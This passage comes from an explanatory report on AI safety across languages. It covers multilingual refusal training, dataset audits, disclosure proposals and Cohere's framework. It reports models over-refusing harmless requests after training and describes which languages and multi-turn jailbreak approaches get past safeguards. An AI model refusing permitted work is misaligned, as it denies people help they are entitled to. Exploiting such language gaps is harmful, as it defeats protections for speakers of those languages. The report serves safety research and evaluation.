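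This evidence is correlational. Oppong and colleagues did not train the models or score their replies, and a model might recognise harm in Hausa through a different pattern from the one it uses in English. Their result also appears to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that a single refusal pattern works across 14 languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* suggests that both can be right, because the shared pattern holds in models that represent safety largely separately from language but not in models that entangle the two.

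### Training in many languages

If transfer from English is unreliable, developers can train in more languages. Azime and colleagues used their African dataset to train guardrail models that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. They also trained refusal detectors, which label whether a reply is a refusal, and these performed 43.9% better on average than existing detectors. Fine-tuning models on the data also made their replies substantially safer overall.

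Such data is hard to produce partly because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided this problem with templates. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled slots, so the name of a drug, for instance, becomes "illicit substance". The model then translates the harmless template and fills the slots in the new language with harmful, harmless or locally relevant terms. The harmless versions help teach a model not to refuse everything that resembles a dangerous request. This method produced about 1.8 million requests in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones.

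Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on this data and then applied DPO. They tested the models in 43 of the training languages, excluding English, and in 16 languages that were not in the training data. The table shows the share of translated harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Untrained languages, before | Untrained languages, after |
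|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

This is strong evidence that refusal training in many languages can carry over to new ones. The same researchers also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the European RefusEU data. The training reduced its rate of harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese from 4.3% to zero on Deng and colleagues' test. But the starting rate was already low, and the test has no harmless requests to check whether the model refuses too often.

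The averages hide weaker transfer to some languages, which matters for the lab's argument. Many of the 16 untrained languages have close relatives in the training data, as Bosnian does in Croatian and Serbian. Hausa and Zulu were the only sub-Saharan African languages among the 16, and Apertus improved least in them. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. Direct training helped Apertus much more in African languages. In Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, which were in the training data, its rate fell from between 14% and 32% to less than 1.5%.

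Training directly in a language did not always work, either. Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was a training language. This may be because Olmo had previously written too little usable Amharic to give harmful answers.

These results give no sign that a stronger trace of the English refusal direction makes a model safer in practice. Oppong and colleagues found the strongest trace in Swahili and none in Hausa, but before the new training, Llama gave harmful answers to 16.8% of requests in Swahili and 8.7% in Hausa. The comparison is rough, because the requests differed and some of Llama's Hausa replies may have been harmless only because they were useless.

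The training had drawbacks. Outside English, the share of harmless requests that Olmo refused rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Apertus's share fell from 10.3% to 6.3% overall but rose from zero to 27.3% in Yoruba. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the dataset's harmless labels. The models also became worse at mathematics, with Llama's score on a test of school-level problems falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

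## What Cohere Labs asks of researchers, developers and governments

Cohere Labs published two sets of recommendations on safety across languages, in December 2024 and May 2025. Both call for reporting which languages a model covers. Much of the evidence that this information is missing comes from a literature survey by Yong and colleagues at Brown University and Cohere Labs. The survey came out in May 2025 and appeared that November at EMNLP, a major language technology conference.

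### The survey behind the call for disclosure

Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read nearly 300 papers and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, leaving just over 200. For each remaining paper, they recorded the topic, the languages studied and whether the authors named those languages.

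Papers on English alone outnumbered all the others in every year, by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English came up nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Every paper on other languages named the languages it studied, but 50.6% of the English-only papers did not, so their readers have to work out from the datasets that the results were shown only in English.

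The survey also looked at companies' technical reports, which were available for 24 of the top models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Of these models, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 had reports that described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it, so the figure is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor safety. It also dates from early 2025, and every model near the top of that ranking has since been replaced.

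The choice of keywords could distort the counts. A paper on hate speech in Nepali may never use the word "safety", even though the survey covers that harm. The search can miss English papers on hate speech for the same reason, so the direction of the error isn't obvious, but researchers on smaller languages may prefer the older terms. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, used a broader search that included "toxicity detection", "bias mitigation" and "harm prevention". They selected 43 studies of safety beyond English and found that publications increased noticeably from late 2023. They left out English-only work, so their count can't test the ten-to-one ratio. They also cite an earlier catalogue of safety datasets in which 78.5% were exclusively in English, which suggests that the dominance of English doesn't depend on the two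 keywords.

The widening gap is weaker evidence, because an absolute gap grows with the field even if English's share stays the same. If English-only papers outnumbered the rest by three to one in both years, the gap would grow from 4 papers to 80 as the field grew from 8 papers to 160. Yong and colleagues quote absolute yearly figures, and they write that the proportional imbalance "remains", not that it has worsened. They also call the growth in multilingual work encouraging.

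The finding about unnamed languages is more reliable, because it compares papers that were all selected the same way. The omission is also easy to fix. Authors who submit to ACL venues can already list the languages they studied on a form, but the answers are private. Yong and colleagues ask the organisers to publish them. They also suggest special conference tracks and shared competitions on multilingual safety, which would take more effort.

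### Average and worst-case scores

Disclosure is of limited use if developers publish only an average, so Yong and colleagues want researchers to report the worst-case score as well. Their example uses results from *All Languages Matter*, a 2024 test in ten languages. The models are old, but their scores still show how an average can differ from the worst case. The last column of the table is recalculated from the same scores, using only the eight languages in which all four models have a score.

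| Model | Average | Worst-case score | Worst case in the eight shared languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 79.0 (Japanese) |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 77.53 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 36.8 (Hindi) |

ChatGPT is the safest of the four models on average, but Google's PaLM-2 has a better worst case because ChatGPT does badly in Bengali. A company that used the averages to choose a model for Bangladesh would have picked the wrong one.

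Yong and colleagues point out that averages are unsuitable for comparing models with different language coverage, but the worst-case score they propose has the same problem. Llama-2's worst-case score looks slightly better than ChatGPT's, but Llama-2 has no score in Arabic or Bengali, and ChatGPT did worst in Bengali. In the eight languages for which all four models have scores, ChatGPT's lowest score is 79.0, above PaLM-2's 70.1 and well above Llama-2's 63.5. Adding a language to a test can raise or lower an average, but it can't raise a worst-case score, so a developer who tests more languages risks looking worse than one who tests fewer. The obvious fix is to publish the score for every language so that readers can compare models on the same languages.

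Cohere Labs also asks developers to issue a disclaimer for any language in which they have done no safety training, so that speakers of that language know about the risk.

### What the lab recommends

In *Translating Safety*, the primer from December 2024, Peppin and colleagues made five recommendations:

1. Safety work, including the tests and the data, should cover many languages and cultures, especially those where a model will be in use.
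2. Developers should deal with multilingual safety at every stage of training.
3. Including more languages in safety training can bring gains in all of them.
4. Reporting on a model's coverage of different languages is critical.
5. People with experience of different languages and cultures should curate the data.

The third recommendation is really a research finding, and it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the lab's case. Peppin and colleagues justify it by the "strong potential for cross-lingual transfer". If transfer were strong in general, safety training in English would largely carry over to other languages, and there would be less need for the other four recommendations. The survey, which shares several authors with the primer, treats it as established that refusal training does not transfer effectively. The two positions are compatible if training in a variety of languages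 carries over better than training in English alone. The experiments with 44 languages described earlier make that plausible, but the primer doesn't draw the distinction.

In *The Multilingual Divide* (May 2025), Peppin and colleagues replaced the five points with three groups of requests, mainly to policymakers. The first group is about datasets. Governments and funders should help create open test sets, some translated so that results are comparable across languages and others written locally, and should pay for long-term annotation in endangered languages. The second is about transparency. Policymakers should encourage companies to state which languages each family of models serves, and someone should analyse how well published safety research covers different languages, as Yong and colleagues did that same month. The third is about supporting research, through funding and through access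 to computing power in regions that have little of it.

Cohere Labs moved its advice on training models from the recommendations to a separate list of lessons from the Aya project. The recommendations that replaced it are mostly about funding, data and computing hardware. This focus follows from the lab's argument that shortages cause the language gap. It also gives governments something they can do, because a ministry that can't fine-tune a model can still fund annotators.

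The request for disclosure became no firmer, though, going from "critical" in December to "encourage" in May. The paper also contains two versions of the list. Both ask companies to state their language coverage, but only the version at the front, not the one in the conclusion, suggests reporting "performance in each language" as an example. Neither explicitly asks for safety results in each language, although the body of the paper explains why such results would be useful. One reason is that governments could then run their own tests on models whose developers disclose support for a given language.

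### Voluntary or required

The verbs in the May recommendations are "support", "encourage", "fund" and "enable". The recommendations don't require companies to do anything or assign specific tasks to public bodies. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) had already called the recommendations in the lab's first primer "broad" and set out to write a version for the European Union that assigns duties to specific offices.

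They began with an experiment. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, translated them with Google Translate into the EU's 24 official languages and sent them to five leading models of mid-2024. For each model they then estimated how the probability $P$ of a harmful answer varied with $X$, the logarithm of a language's share of a large public collection of web text:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 X)}}$$

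A negative $\beta_1$ means a model is less safe in languages with less text. Only GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 had a statistically significant negative $\beta_1$, at −0.15 and −0.19. If the logarithm is the natural one, a tenfold drop in text raises the odds of a harmful answer by about 41% for GPT-4o and 55% for Mistral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear relationship between safety and the amount of text, and no model refused harmless requests significantly more often in languages with less text. The translations were imperfect, and of 19 harmful requests that drew compliance in Latvian, two had become harmless when translated from English.

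The link appeared in two of five models, which is weak evidence that all models have this problem. The result better supports a reporting rule, because outsiders could not have known which models would have the link.

Kanepajs and colleagues propose a rule for general-purpose models "entailing systemic risks", the EU AI Act's category for the most powerful ones. Developers of these models would have to report how capable each one is in the EU's 24 official languages and how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in all languages, and the EU's AI Office would enforce this. Covering all languages for jailbreaks makes sense because attackers can choose any language. It would also benefit people outside Europe, since companies tend to release the same models everywhere.

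Kanepajs and colleagues do not propose a minimum score, because they consider it premature to require a set level on any one benchmark while the field has no agreed way to measure multilingual safety. They expect stricter limits to follow as the measurements improve, as happened with disclosure rules for carbon emissions. Their proposal is mandatory, but like the lab's it asks for information first. The two disagree over whether companies will supply that information voluntarily, and the lab's own survey, with its 5 reports out of 24, seems to support Kanepajs and colleagues on that question.

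A basic version of the rule would cost little to follow. The study spent less than $200 on computing to test five models in 24 languages. Tests by native speakers would cost far more, but still little compared with the $100 million or more that a leading model already cost to develop at the time. A more serious worry, which Kanepajs and colleagues acknowledge, is that companies might treat the reports as a formality. "All languages" also can't mean all 7,000, so a regulator would have to choose a sample, and developers might train for it if they could predict it. Finally, a public table of the languages in which a model is easiest to jailbreak would help attackers. Giving the detailed results to the regulator and publishing a coarser version might deal with that, but it would tell less to the users whom the disclosure is meant to inform.

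### What governments have done

Peppin and colleagues accuse governments and companies of a "huge oversight". They say that four efforts do not explicitly or prominently mention safety across languages: the safety commitments that 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, the international network of government AI safety institutes, the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and a red-teaming challenge run by Singapore. This is open to argument, because an initiative can deal with languages without giving them prominence. Singapore's challenge is also an odd example, because Peppin and colleagues themselves describe it as part of an effort to build capacity for safety testing across South East Asia, where a test confined to English would miss most of what people type. In the December primer, they had cited the same four efforts more mildly, as part of a global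 push that faces an "often overlooked" challenge.

Since 2024, the government institutes have tested models in languages other than English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes the third joint test by an international network of institutes, published in 2025. It examined whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) would assist fraud or leak sensitive information. Kenya's institute contributed a part in Kiswahili with 156 tasks, some written by Kenyans and most machine-translated. LLM judges differed most from human judges in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu.

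The exercise is the kind of work the lab called for, because it involved native speakers and included a check on the judge. But it was narrow, covering neither jailbreaks nor content such as hate speech and self-harm. Onuoha and colleagues warn that people who hear of it may wrongly conclude that Kiswahili safety has now been tested.

### How a list of languages can mislead

The disclosure that the lab recommends carries the same danger. A company can truthfully write that it tested a model in 14 languages even if its data in one of them consists of a few hundred machine-translated requests that one person checked. Onuoha and colleagues, who work with the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, examined 20 datasets, judging each language in a dataset separately, and compared Hausa, Swahili and French.

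Their clearest example is UbuntuGuard, the African safety benchmark by Abdullahi and colleagues. Its makers processed Hausa and Swahili the same way and set a minimum translation quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents, which set out the rules a model should follow, scored 93.30. The Hausa ones scored 66.37, but the makers released them anyway. Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the translation system could handle Hausa but not Hausa policy documents. One native speaker had checked 20 samples in each language.

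Other problems can be found only by opening the files. *TukaBench*, a jailbreak test for African languages, describes 986 Hausa requests, but 300 are available. Another project advertises 17,150 labelled tweets, but its data folder doesn't exist. Four Swahili datasets that look independent draw on much of the same pool of tweets, so a model that passes two of them has not necessarily passed two separate tests.

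Onuoha and colleagues found no data on self-harm or sexual content written by native speakers of Hausa or Swahili. For self-harm in Hausa, they found no translated data either. People often raise these subjects through euphemism, which translation from English is likely to miss. French has native data on both subjects from Cohere Labs' Aya Red-teaming dataset, but none on misinformation. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected it around an election. The data available in a language depends partly on what local researchers found urgent, and the language's general level of resources is a poor guide to which subjects are covered.

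The audit's authors acknowledge that one person graded each language in each dataset, that nobody measured how consistent the grades were, and that the search for datasets was not exhaustive. The findings about the missing files and the failed threshold don't depend on those grades.

A useful disclosure would therefore include, along with the language, the number of requests tested, who wrote them, which harms they cover and whether they are single requests or whole conversations. The last detail matters because a developer who tested only single requests in Swahili could report a good result and miss attacks that work over a conversation. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski in which translated single requests in low-resource African languages had largely stopped working as jailbreaks, while attacks spread over a conversation still succeeded roughly 42% to 71% of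 the time, about as often as in English.

### Cohere's own disclosure

Cohere sets out its approach to risk in the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*. In the first published version, preventing harmful output in "multilingual enterprise use cases" is one of three goals for reducing harm, and the company commits to testing its models in the languages its customers use for business. Cohere also holds that a model can cause harm by refusing requests, for example if it refuses to summarise CVs more often in other languages than in English. Most of the arguments in the lab's primers also appear in the framework.

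But the framework doesn't list the languages or give results for any of them. Its one example of a published safety test is BOLD, which tests for bias using English prompts. The framework also treats a new model as acceptable for release if tests show no significant regression from earlier ones, so a model that was unsafe in Tamil could have an equally unsafe successor that passes. This rule would protect Tamil speakers only if Cohere had tested in Tamil, looked at those results separately and started with a model that was acceptably safe.

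A framework is a statement of policy, so results for each language would more naturally appear in a report on a particular model. Yong and colleagues, three of whom worked at Cohere Labs, cite the report on Cohere's Command A, along with reports from Meta and OpenAI, as examples of serious work on multilingual safety, but add that such efforts "remain limited in scope". Anthropic's pooled figures are also limited. They meet Cohere Labs' request to state language coverage, but they don't show how safe a model is in any one language.

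Cohere's customers particularly need the figures. Many run its models on their own servers, where Cohere can't see how people use them, and the framework makes those customers responsible for monitoring. In the South Asian tests described earlier, Cohere's two models had the most uneven rates of safe replies across languages. A bank that plans to offer one of these models to customers in Punjabi would need the Punjabi result before launch, and the framework doesn't commit Cohere to providing it.
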